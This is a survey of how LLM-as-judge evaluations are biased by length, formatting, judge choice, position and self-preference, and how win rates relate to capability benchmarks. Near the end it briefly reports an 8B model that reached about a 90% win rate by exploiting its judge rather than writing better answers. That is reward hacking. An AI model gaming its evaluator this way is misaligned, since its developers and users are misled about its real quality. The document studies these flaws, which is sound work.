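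*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) retested the Tülu 2 models with GPT-4 Turbo as both the reference model and the judge. The first test used AlpacaEval's standard reference answers, which average 364 words. The second used the paper's own method, AdapAlpaca, which has five sets of GPT-4 Turbo answers, each written to a different 200-word range. AdapAlpaca compares each answer from the tested model with a reference answer in the same range.

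The next table shows how this correction and the regression change the gap between sizes. Gaps are in log-odds, and the brackets give the larger model's predicted win rate against the smaller one. The Qwen1.5, Llama 3 and Vicuna figures come from a July 2024 leaderboard archived by Klu, and the Guanaco figures come from Dubois and colleagues.

| Models | Correction | Raw gap | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
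| Tülu 2, 7B and 70B | Length-matched references | 0.75 (68%) | 0.68 (66%) |
| Tülu 2 with DPO, 7B and 70B | Length-matched references | 0.72 (67%) | 0.79 (69%) |
| Qwen1.5, 7B and 72B | Regression | 0.99 (73%) | 1.21 (77%) |
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | Regression | 0.53 (63%) | 0.57 (64%) |
| Vicuna 1.3, 13B and 33B | Regression | 0.64 (66%) | 0.57 (64%) |
| Guanaco, 7B and 13B | Regression | 0.19 (55%) | 0.03 (51%) |

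The changes for Tülu 2 are well within sampling error, since each gap has a standard error of about 0.2. The raw gap was also about the same before and after DPO, so the widening that Ivison and colleagues measured against text-davinci-003 may have been partly due to chance or to the choice of reference model.

Adjusting for length changed the gap between sizes the most for Qwen1.5, where it widened. The 72B model's win rate rose from 26.5% to 36.6%, while the 7B model's rose only from 11.8% to 14.7%. Short answers evidently accounted for more of the 72B model's losses in the regression.

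In the Guanaco family, answers did get longer with size, averaging 1,364 characters for the 7B model and 1,774 for the 13B model. The 13B model had a raw win rate of 3.5%, compared with 2.9% for the 7B model. After correcting for length, the rates were 3.0% and 2.9%. These figures suggest that length explains most of the 13B model's lead, but the raw lead was only about five prompts out of 805, too few to distinguish from chance.

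Verbosity seems to depend more on tuning than on size. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) measured how much unnecessary length models added when prompts called for a brief answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, added the least, less than much stronger models such as GPT-5. The paper concludes that scale does not inherently cause excess length.

It is less clear how much of preference tuning's benefit comes from length. Hu and colleagues found that matching the length of the references removed between a third and a half of DPO's gain in log-odds, depending on model size. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) gives a higher share, citing earlier research as evidence that length accounts for most of the apparent gain from RLHF in chat.

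Length is therefore a bigger problem for comparisons between families. Zephyr-Beta, a 7B model tuned with DPO, scored 86.3% against text-davinci-003, almost the same as Tülu 2 70B without DPO at 86.6%. Zephyr's answers averaged 2,721 characters, 2.7 times as long as Tülu's. The second version of Xwin-LM-13B, which beat GPT-4 in 70% of comparisons, averaged 2,748 characters, about twice GPT-4's average on the AlpacaEval leaderboard.

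Comparisons between old and new models have the same problem. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that average output length on benchmark questions grows about 2.2-fold a year for non-reasoning models and fivefold for reasoning models. When a new 8B model beats an old 70B model on raw win rate, some of its advantage may come from longer answers.

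### When a longer answer is better

A longer answer may be better because it contains more information, but length control treats a preference for longer answers as a bias. Hu and colleagues argue that the quality a judge perceives has two parts. "Desirability" does not depend on length and covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer, which they estimate with conditional entropy, a measure of how much the answer adds given the prompt. In their account, length affects the win rate mainly through information mass.

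In a test that used altered versions of GPT-4 Turbo's answers, length alone was evidently not enough to win. Pasting the same answer three times added length but no information, and the tripled answer's win rate against the original fell below 50%. Answers padded with unrelated detail also lost most comparisons. When the instructions asked for thorough coverage instead, the answers contained more information and won more often.

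They also had GPT-4 Turbo write answers of different lengths and compared them with its standard ones.

| Requested words | Average words | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The judge's preference for longer answers stops somewhere around 700 words. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less consistent.

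A prompt can exploit both parts of quality at once. When Hu and colleagues told Llama 3 70B to be detailed, relevant and logical, its raw win rate rose from 34.3% to 56.5%. That is an increase of 0.91 in log-odds, compared with a gap of 0.53 between Llama 3 8B and 70B in the table of sizes.

Longer answers can also score better when a rubric lists what they should contain. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compared concise, default and detailed answers from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max to 406 clinical scenarios. DeepSeek's median answer grew from 506 to 1,905 characters and Qwen's from 824 to 2,519, and both models' scores rose with length. The paper notes that the instructions also changed the content, so the experiment can't separate the effects of length and content. Dubois and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation. GPT-4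 Turbo's concise answers still scored only 41.9% after length control, either because the correction was incomplete or because the answers left out something useful.

### What length control can remove wrongly

Setting the length term to zero may remove part of a real advantage if a 70B model writes more because it covers a point the 7B model missed. If the larger model says the same thing in fewer words, as Tülu 2 70B may have done, the correction properly removes a disadvantage. The regression can't separate useful length from padding, because it uses only character counts and verdicts.

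Hu and colleagues asked 25 people who work with language models to judge some of the same comparisons. The raters preferred GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers to its standard ones 10.8% of the time. The judge's raw win rate was 16.0%, but its length-controlled rate was 35.2%. For answers written with the detailed, relevant and logical prompt, the raters' win rate was 66.7%, the judge's raw rate was 70.2% and its length-controlled rate was 49.4%. Hu and colleagues conclude that length control is unreliable because length affects what people prefer.

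This test is only partly fair, because length control estimates the result for answers of equal length, while the raters judged answers of unequal length. The two results should therefore differ. The test does show that a length-controlled win rate shouldn't be read as the share of users who would prefer a model's answers as written.

The regression also becomes unreliable when one model nearly always writes much more than the reference. In the table of lengths, increasing the answer length from 708 to 913 words lowered the raw win rate by 4 points but the corrected one by 18. A likely reason is that tanh is then close to 1 on almost every prompt, so the length term barely varies and the regression can't separate it from the model term. Few answers are the same length as the reference, so there is little data for estimating the win rate at equal length.

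Matching references by length has limits as well. When GPT-4 Turbo was told to be concise, its answers scored only 28% against its own reference answers from the same length range. The 200-word ranges may be too wide to match very short answers closely, or the instruction to be concise may have made the answers worse in other ways.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that the length-controlled win rate of one model based on Llama 3 8B still varied from 23% to 29% depending on the requested length. That range is 0.31 in log-odds, more than half of the corrected gap between Llama 3 8B and 70B. The paper argues that many prompts have no well-defined ideal length and proposes stating the desired length in the prompt, so that both models have the same target.

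### Formatting and style control on Chatbot Arena

Formatting may also influence voters. Chat models often use Markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold text and lists. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced "style control", which adds four features to the Bradley-Terry regression: answer length in tokens and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Each feature is the difference between the two answers divided by their total,

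(feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B),

and then normalised. A 20-token difference therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. As in Dekoninck and colleagues' method, all models share one coefficient per feature, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each model.

In LMSYS's regression, length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent preference for lists was therefore a preference for longer answers, which tend to contain lists.

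Style control lowered the ranks of smaller models in three proprietary families, whose parameter counts are unpublished.

| Family | Larger model's rank, before and after | Smaller model's rank, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) and GPT-4o-mini | 7th, 6th | 6th, 11th |
| Grok-2 and Grok-2-mini | 2nd, 5th | 6th, 18th |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash (August 2024) | 2nd, 2nd | 6th, 9th |

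GPT-4o-mini ranked above this version of GPT-4o before the style correction and five places below it afterwards. In all three families, style had raised the smaller model's rank relative to the larger one's. A small change in rating can move a model several places when many models have similar ratings, so the change in rating points may have been modest.

The effect on open models is less clear, because the published tables cover only 20 leading models and include no open family at two sizes. LMSYS says in its summary that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but the full correction left it sixth overall and moved it from fourth to third on hard prompts. Athene-70B, another open model, fell from 16th to 17th overall but rose from 11th to 7th on hard prompts.

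LMSYS warns that these estimates are observational. A step-by-step explanation, for example, can make an answer both longer and more accurate, and the regression would count some of that benefit as style. LMSYS proposed randomised trials to measure the effect of style directly. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji count and emotional tone to the regression.

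## Does the choice of judge change which model looks better?

Changing the judge often reverses the order of closely matched models. It can also change the size of the gap between models without changing their order. Judges that agree well with people usually get clear differences right. A judge that agrees poorly with people can be wrong about half of the clear differences it reports, and collecting more of its verdicts doesn't fix this.

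### One model, two scores

Llama-2-Chat 70B scored 94.5% on AlpacaEval in tests by Ivison and colleagues, but 92.66% in the results table of Xwin-LM's *Xwin LM 70B V0.1*. Both tests used the original AlpacaEval, which at the time used GPT-4 as its judge without specifying a version, so an update by OpenAI could change the results. Ivison and colleagues used GPT-4-0613, the June 2023 version, throughout.

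Xwin-LM's figure for GPT-4, 95.28%, matches the 95.3% on the official leaderboard, so its Llama-2-Chat figures probably come from there too. The table does not include the 7B version.

| Model | Xwin-LM's table | Ivison and colleagues | Difference (points) | Difference (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | – | 87.3% | – | – |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 81.09% | 91.4% | 10.3 | 0.91 |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 92.66% | 94.5% | 1.8 | 0.31 |
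| Xwin-LM-70B | 95.57% | 95.8% | 0.2 | 0.06 |

The difference for the 70B model is about 1.5 standard errors and could be chance, but for the 13B model it is about six. This changes the apparent effect of size. Xwin-LM's figures imply that the 70B model would win 75% of direct comparisons with the 13B, while Ivison and colleagues' figures imply 62%.

A more generous judge should have raised every model's log-odds by a similar amount, but Xwin-LM-70B's hardly changed, so the judge's version probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The models' answers probably differed too. Ivison and colleagues let each model write up to 8,192 tokens and set no special stop sequences, and a different system prompt could also have changed the answers. Neither source explains the difference.

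The judge's instructions affect its choices, as does its version. The *AlpacaEval* documentation compares several sets of instructions for GPT-4. Depending on the instructions, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human raters on 65% to 69% of pairs and chose the longer answer 60% to 74% of the time.

### Five judges, the same answers

To isolate the effect of the judge, an evaluator has to give several judges the same answers. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) did this with 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons from 2025, which covered nine models in 33 pairings. A visitor had picked a winner in every comparison. Five models from three companies judged each pair of answers in both orders, and if a judge picked a different answer after the swap, Han and Kim recorded a tie. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, though they later dropped a sixth judge.

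They measured agreement on single comparisons with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. They also ranked the nine models by each judge's verdicts and by the human votes. The last column of the table covers the 23 pairs of models where the human votes had a statistically significant winner. It gives the number of these on which the judge also reached a significant result, and how many of those results matched the voters'.

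| Judge | Kappa | Kendall correlation with voters' ranking | Pairs ranked in a different order, of 36 | Significant results that matched voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 7 of 14 |

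Han and Kim predicted a median rank correlation above 0.8, but it was 0.67. GPT-6 Luna was the worst judge by a wide margin. It ran with reasoning turned off, so its poor result may be due more to that setting than to the model. Without GPT-6 Luna, the median was still only 0.78.

The kappas are low partly because only one person voted on each comparison, and people often disagree. Voters' ties had also been removed, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement. When Lushtaku and colleagues judged 200 Arena comparisons themselves, their kappa with the original voters was only about 0.2.

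More verdicts helped only when the judge already agreed with human voters. On 22 of the 23 clear pairs, 25 verdicts from Haiku or Flash-Lite were enough to find the voters' winner reliably. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Opus failed on eight pairs and Luna on 16.

### Position bias

Judges differ widely in position bias, where swapping the order of two answers changes the verdict. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, changed its verdict on 32% of pairs from LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons. Judges from the MiniMax M2 series changed theirs on 12% to 15%. Across eight judges, the more accurate ones were much less affected by order.

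Randomising the order stops this bias from favouring either model, but it still pulls the win rate towards 50%. Suppose the verdict depends only on position for a share f of prompts, and the model wins a share w of the rest. With a random order, it wins half of the position-dependent prompts on average, so

measured win rate = (1 − f)w + f/2.

If w is 75%, the measured win rate is 71% when f is 15% and 67% when f is 32%. Without randomisation, a judge that favours the first answer on 15% of prompts would give the same model a win rate of 79% if the model's answers always came first and 64% if they always came second.

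### Self-preference

Some judges also favour their own answers or those of related models. Han and Kim compared each judge's scores with the human votes and grouped the results by the company that made the tested model. The next table shows how many percentage points higher or lower each judge scored a company's models than the voters did.

| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
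|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |

Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured their own company's models. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine models, while Opus and Sonnet ranked it fourth. But Haiku scored Anthropic's models lower than voters did, and Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's models over those of its own maker. A judge's rankings can evidently differ from people's for reasons unrelated to who made the model.

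All five judges scored Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, the only open-weight model in the study, lower than voters did. The judges may have been unfair to it, or they may have caught mistakes that voters missed. Either way, a comparison between an open model and a proprietary one can depend heavily on the judge. The choice of judge should matter less when comparing two sizes of one open family, because a penalty that applies equally to both sizes mostly cancels out.

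### Models trained on the judge's outputs

A judge that prefers its own style may also favour models that have learned to imitate that style. AlpacaEval's maintainers warn on the leaderboard that GPT-4 may favour models fine-tuned on its outputs. Many open models have been fine-tuned this way. For example, GPT-4 wrote about 15% of the examples used to tune Tülu 2, and about another 35% came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users shared.

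A judge that rewards style could overrate small distilled models in particular. A 7B model can learn a larger model's tone, layout and usual way of opening an answer from a modest number of examples, but it can't acquire the larger model's knowledge so easily. Suppose people would prefer a distilled 7B model's answers to those of an undistilled 70B model 40% of the time. A style preference worth 0.5 in log-odds would raise the measured win rate to 52% and put the smaller model ahead.

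One result from Ivison and colleagues is consistent with such an effect. Llama 2 7B won 72.3% of comparisons after tuning on ShareGPT alone, compared with 64.5% after tuning on their older mixture, which also contained many human-written examples. GPT-4 may have favoured a familiar style, or tuning on ShareGPT may have taught the model to write answers that people also like. We would need human ratings of the same answers to distinguish these explanations.

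The advantage matters most when only one of the models being compared had this training. All sizes of Tülu 2 learned from the same examples, so the advantage should have little effect on the gap between its 7B and 70B versions. Qwen3 models of 14B and below learned from larger Qwen models, so a Qwen judge might favour them. There is less reason to expect this of GPT-4 Turbo.

### Do stronger judges or panels solve the problem?

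A more capable judge doesn't always match human preferences better. In Han and Kim's study, Haiku agreed with voters more than the larger Opus and Sonnet did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation, but they can't test this with their data.

Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3 judges from 1.7B to 32B and four successive MiniMax releases on four sets of judgments. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant improvements were between 1.7B and 4B, on two of the four sets. No judge was best on all four. Upgrading the judge can therefore change published win rates without making them more accurate.

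Judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of combining them. When Yang and colleagues took the majority of five verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B on LLMBar, accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Mixing different models also helped less than it would have if their errors were independent. In Han and Kim's study, the majority verdict of all five judges had a rank correlation of 0.78 with voters, lower than that of the two best judges alone.

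Agreement between two judges doesn't prove they are right either. Haiku and Flash-Lite reached the same conclusion on all 23 clear pairs, including the one they both got wrong. Requiring Luna to agree with either of them removed most of Luna's mistakes, but only eight pairs still had a conclusion. Han and Kim also cite an analysis by Arena's team, in which twelve judges assessed 1,460 comparisons. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

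### How judge errors shrink a gap

Suppose people prefer a model's answer to the reference's on a share θ of prompts, and the judge picks the answer people prefer with probability a, whichever model wrote it. The judge then records a win in two ways: by correctly recognising a real win, or by mistaking a loss for a win. The measured win rate p is therefore

p = aθ + (1 − a)(1 − θ) = (2a − 1)θ + (1 − a).

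If the judge is right 80% of the time, this becomes p = 0.6θ + 0.2. True win rates of 70% and 75% appear as 62% and 65%, so a gap of 5 points shrinks to 3. Detecting the smaller gap takes about three times as many prompts. In a direct comparison, if people would prefer a 70B model to a 7B model 75% of the time, the win rate measured with this judge would be 65%.

An error rate of 20% is plausible. According to *AlpacaEval*, the majority of four GPT-4 verdicts differed from the majority of four human verdicts on 28.4% of pairs, though this probably overstates GPT-4's systematic disagreement with people. However, the error rate can't be the same for every pair of models. A judge with a constant error rate of 20% could never report a win rate above 80%, yet GPT-4 gave several models more than 90% against text-davinci-003. Unless its mistakes favoured those models, GPT-4 must have made far fewer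 mistakes when one answer was much better.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, allow for this by extending the Bradley-Terry model:

P(judge k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ_k(a − b))).

Here a and b are the two models' strengths, and γ_k describes how sharply judge k distinguishes between them. A low γ_k makes close comparisons nearly random while leaving lopsided ones mostly correct. Because γ_k varies, the measured gap in log-odds depends on the judge. After DPO, Tülu 2's 7B and 70B models were 1.22 apart according to GPT-4, which implies a 77% win rate for the larger one. With a judge half as sharp, the gap would be 0.61 and the implied win rate 65%. In simulations, when the analysis ignored these differences between judges, its confidence intervals became less reliable as the number of comparisons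 grew. Messing found the same problem with a single judge.

### Correcting for the errors

If the judge's error rates are known, an evaluator can reverse the calculation. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical testing that allows for two different error rates. Let q₁ be the probability that the judge recognises a real win, and q₀ the probability that it recognises a real loss. The estimated true win rate is

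θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

For the judge that is right 80% of the time, correcting a measured win rate of 62% gives (0.62 − 0.20)/0.60 = 70%, which is the true rate. Unequal error rates can also raise the measured win rate. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7, a model with a true win rate of 50% appears to win 60% of the time.

Estimating q₁ and q₀ requires human verdicts on a sample of the same comparisons. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, it took about 200 verdicts to narrow the 95% interval to 10 points, even with unlimited judged prompts. They also tested the correction on Chatbot Arena data for six models, using a tenth of the human votes for calibration and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The correction removed most of the bias, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on average. That is far too wide to separate Tülu 2's 7B and 13B models, which were 5 points apart before DPO.

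Anyone with 200 human verdicts could use them to estimate the win rate directly instead of calibrating a judge. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal error rates has to be right at least 85% of the time before calibration is more precise. If the judge is right 80% of the time and the true win rate is 50%, the standard error is about 4.7 points with calibration and 3.5 with human verdicts alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Arena data was accurate enough to make calibration worthwhile, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, where the task is easier, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

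The correction can also make a comparison worse. Fiedler studied the case where an evaluator measures the judge's error rates once and uses them for two models. The formula divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, so a small value greatly magnifies any difference between the judge's error rates on the two models.

Fiedler tested this with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. The judges marked each answer right or wrong instead of comparing two answers. Based on the known answers, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen.

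| Estimate of Gemma's lead over Qwen | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected separately for each model, by another method | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Both judges ranked Gemma 3 below Qwen, although Gemma 3 was the better model. Using the same correction for both models made the error roughly two to three times as large, and the resulting confidence intervals excluded the true value. Calibrating separately for each model put Gemma 3 ahead but exaggerated its lead. The judges erred because they graded Gemma 3's answers much less accurately than Qwen's. Self-preference was not the cause, since even Gemma 4, a related model, underrated Gemma 3.

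The same could happen between two sizes of one family, for example if a 70B model's wrong answers are more convincing than a 7B model's. Fiedler recommends checking the judge's error rates separately for each model before using the same rates for both, which requires human labels for both models. This check is necessary but not sufficient. On mathematics questions, the error rates looked similar enough, but the shared correction still produced a significant lead for Qwen when the models were practically level.

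### Why a high rank correlation isn't enough

Benchmark developers often defend a model judge by showing that its ranking correlates strongly with a human one, as with the 0.98 for length-controlled AlpacaEval. When the models range from very weak to very strong, such a figure says little about close comparisons. For n models without ties, the Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

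where d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. Take 20 models and a judge that swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list. Every model is one place off, so Σd² is 20 and the correlation is 0.985. The judge has got all ten of these close pairs wrong and still looks almost perfect. Among only the top four models, the same mistakes would give a correlation of 0.6.

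Correlations fall when the models are closer in quality. Lushtaku and colleagues compared judges with human votes on 20 strong models from Chatbot Arena, using 100 English prompts per model.

| Judge | Kappa | Spearman correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.13 | 0.78 (0.47–0.92) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.12 | 0.75 (0.41–0.93) |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.11 | 0.75 (0.39–0.91) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 0.17 | 0.73 (0.37–0.91) |
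| Gemma-4-31B | 0.17 | 0.72 (0.36–0.91) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.15 | 0.69 (0.29–0.92) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.14 | 0.67 (0.28–0.87) |

The intervals overlap too much for the correlations to show which judge is best. Kappa is more informative here because it uses every comparison instead of only 20 positions in a list. Among the three Qwen3.5 judges, kappa rose with size but the rank correlation did not. Skywork-Critic-70B, a model trained specifically for judging, had the lowest kappa (0.08) and the lowest correlation (0.48).

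Lushtaku and colleagues' estimated ratings are off by 54 points on average. If the errors for two models were independent, the estimated gap between them would typically be off by about 76 points, which is about as large as the 64 to 81 points separating Llama 2-Chat 7B and 70B in Arena's human votes. This comparison somewhat overstates the judge's error, because some of the 54 points is sampling error and two models from one family probably share part of the judge's bias, which would cancel when one rating is subtracted from the other.

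## Do higher win rates reflect greater capability?

When developers tune several sizes of a model in the same way, win rates and scores on capability benchmarks rise together, so a higher win rate is good evidence of greater capability. A higher win rate is much weaker evidence when the models were tuned differently, because preference tuning can raise a small model's win rate almost as much as a tenfold increase in size, while barely changing its scores on knowledge and mathematics benchmarks.

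### A 7B model level with a 70B model

After DPO, Tülu 2 7B won 85.1% of its comparisons on the original AlpacaEval, and Tülu 2 70B without DPO won 86.6%. The difference of 1.5 points is smaller than its standard error of 1.7, so the win rates don't show which model is better. Ivison and colleagues also ran both models on tests with checkable answers, and the 70B model scored far higher.

| Test | 7B | 7B with DPO | 70B without DPO | Share of the gap that DPO closed |
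|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 73.9% | 85.1% | 86.6% | 88% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 50.4% | 50.7% | 67.3% | 2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 34.0% | 34.5% | 73.0% | 1% |
| Codex-Eval (programming) | 36.9% | 40.0% | 68.5% | 10% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 48.5% | 45.5% | 68.4% | none |

DPO raised the 7B model's win rate by 11.2 points but its MMLU score by only 0.3. The 70B model still solved more than twice as many GSM8K mathematics problems. All the GSM8K scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests a set of 200 questions and a standard error of about three points. DPO's effects on GSM8K at the three sizes (+0.5, +3.5 and −1.5) could therefore be chance, but the 38.5-point gap between the 7B and 70B models is too large for that.

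Other models in the same tests also have win rates that don't match their benchmark scores. Llama-2-Chat 7B won 87.3% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, slightly more than Tülu 2 70B without DPO, but solved 12% of the GSM8K problems. The June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 won 91.8% and 91.2%, although GPT-4 scored 18.5 points higher on GSM8K and 15.7 points higher on MMLU. This is partly because the reference model, text-davinci-003, is weak enough that an answer without serious flaws usually beats its answer.

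Changing the tuning data can move win rates and benchmark scores in opposite directions. Llama 2 7B had a higher win rate when tuned only on ShareGPT conversations than on the team's older mixture, but it solved only 20% of GSM8K problems, compared with 37%. The older mixture included GSM8K's training problems with worked solutions, so some of its advantage came from training on very similar questions.

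### Models that imitate ChatGPT

An experiment from earlier in 2023 shows how a judge can miss a gap of this kind. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) tested the then-popular idea that fine-tuning a small open model on ChatGPT's answers would give it most of ChatGPT's ability. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 1.5B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B on up to 150 million tokens from about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers in a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord.

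Crowd workers then compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. Three workers judged each pair. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, and GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends. The prompts included no coding questions because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably.

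Training on imitation data did not improve the base models' scores on tests with checkable answers, and sometimes lowered them. The clearest example is Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that can be answered from Wikipedia.

| Model | Base model | Tuned on general ChatGPT answers | Tuned on factual questions like those in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

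ChatGPT scored 31. Narrow imitation worked fairly well with only 6,000 examples generated by ChatGPT. Broad imitation taught the models to copy ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time before tuning and 81% after the most tuning. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83% of the time. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%.

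In one example from Gudibande and colleagues, ChatGPT and an imitation model explain how actor-critic methods, a kind of reinforcement learning, improve on an older algorithm called REINFORCE. Both answers open with an overview, list several differences and close with a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct. The imitation model's answer looks just as confident, but the researchers describe it as completely inaccurate. A rater would need to know the subject or spend time checking to notice the errors.

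Adding imitation data soon stopped raising the crowd workers' ratings, but moving to a larger base model raised both the ratings and the test scores. The workers could therefore detect differences in capability when model size varied and the tuning data stayed the same. They misjudged capability when they compared ChatGPT with a model tuned to sound like it.

This experiment tested only supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show what preference tuning or much larger sets of imitation data would do. Distillation with far more data and better methods has since become a standard way to build strong small models.

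### What judges reward

A model judge can be lenient about facts even when its instructions mention them. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) took the answers of a version of Llama 3 8B that did well on Arena-Hard and made several altered sets, each changed in one way. In one set, they changed an important fact in each answer, for example by stating that a condition never holds when it always does. In the others, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the answers but kept their factual claims. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge.

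| Change to the answers | Loss of Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The ranking is less damning than it looks because the changes differ in extent. Sarcasm affects every sentence, while the factual change affects one claim in an answer that may otherwise be better than the reference. Extreme compression can also remove useful content. But few users would consider a false central claim only slightly worse than bland wording, and a small judge evidently missed many of these false claims or did not penalize them.

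Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges to rate answers overall and on five criteria. Across the tested models, style scores had an average correlation of 0.999 with overall scores, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. This doesn't prove that style determined the verdicts, because a judge that prefers an answer for any reason may also rate its style highly, and correctness also followed the overall score closely.

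Training a model against a judge makes the problem worse. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports that an 8B model trained this way reached a win rate of about 90% on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts by exploiting the judge rather than writing better answers.

### Does preference tuning ever add capability?

Results from Tülu 3 are more favourable to preference tuning. Lambert and colleagues published scores for 8B and 70B models after each training stage. The 8B model with DPO scored 7.2 points higher than the 70B model without it on AlpacaEval 2.0's length-controlled win rate. The 70B model still led on every test of knowledge and mathematics in the next table, though DPO narrowed its lead on all of them except PopQA.

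| Test | 8B before DPO | 8B after DPO | 70B before DPO | Share of the gap that DPO closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 12.4% | 33.5% | 26.3% | 152% |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 72.8% | 81.1% | 82.1% | 89% |
| GSM8K | 76.2% | 84.3% | 91.1% | 54% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 31.5% | 42.0% | 53.7% | 47% |
| MMLU | 65.9% | 68.7% | 78.9% | 22% |
| PopQA (facts, many of them obscure) | 29.3% | 29.3% | 48.6% | 0% |

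In Tülu 3, DPO closed about half the gap in mathematics, compared with almost none in Tülu 2. The preference data probably explain much of the difference. Tülu 2 used UltraFeedback, a general dataset, while Tülu 3 used answer pairs chosen to improve particular skills, including mathematics and following precise instructions. Some of the answers in those pairs came from the model being tuned. Factual recall didn't improve at all, as one would expect if models have to learn obscure facts during pretraining.

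In *EngGPT2* (2026), the preference stage raised scores on benchmarks with checkable answers more than the earlier instruction tuning did. The model's score rose from 50.7 to 57.3 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 53 to 70 on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so the model gained about five problems.

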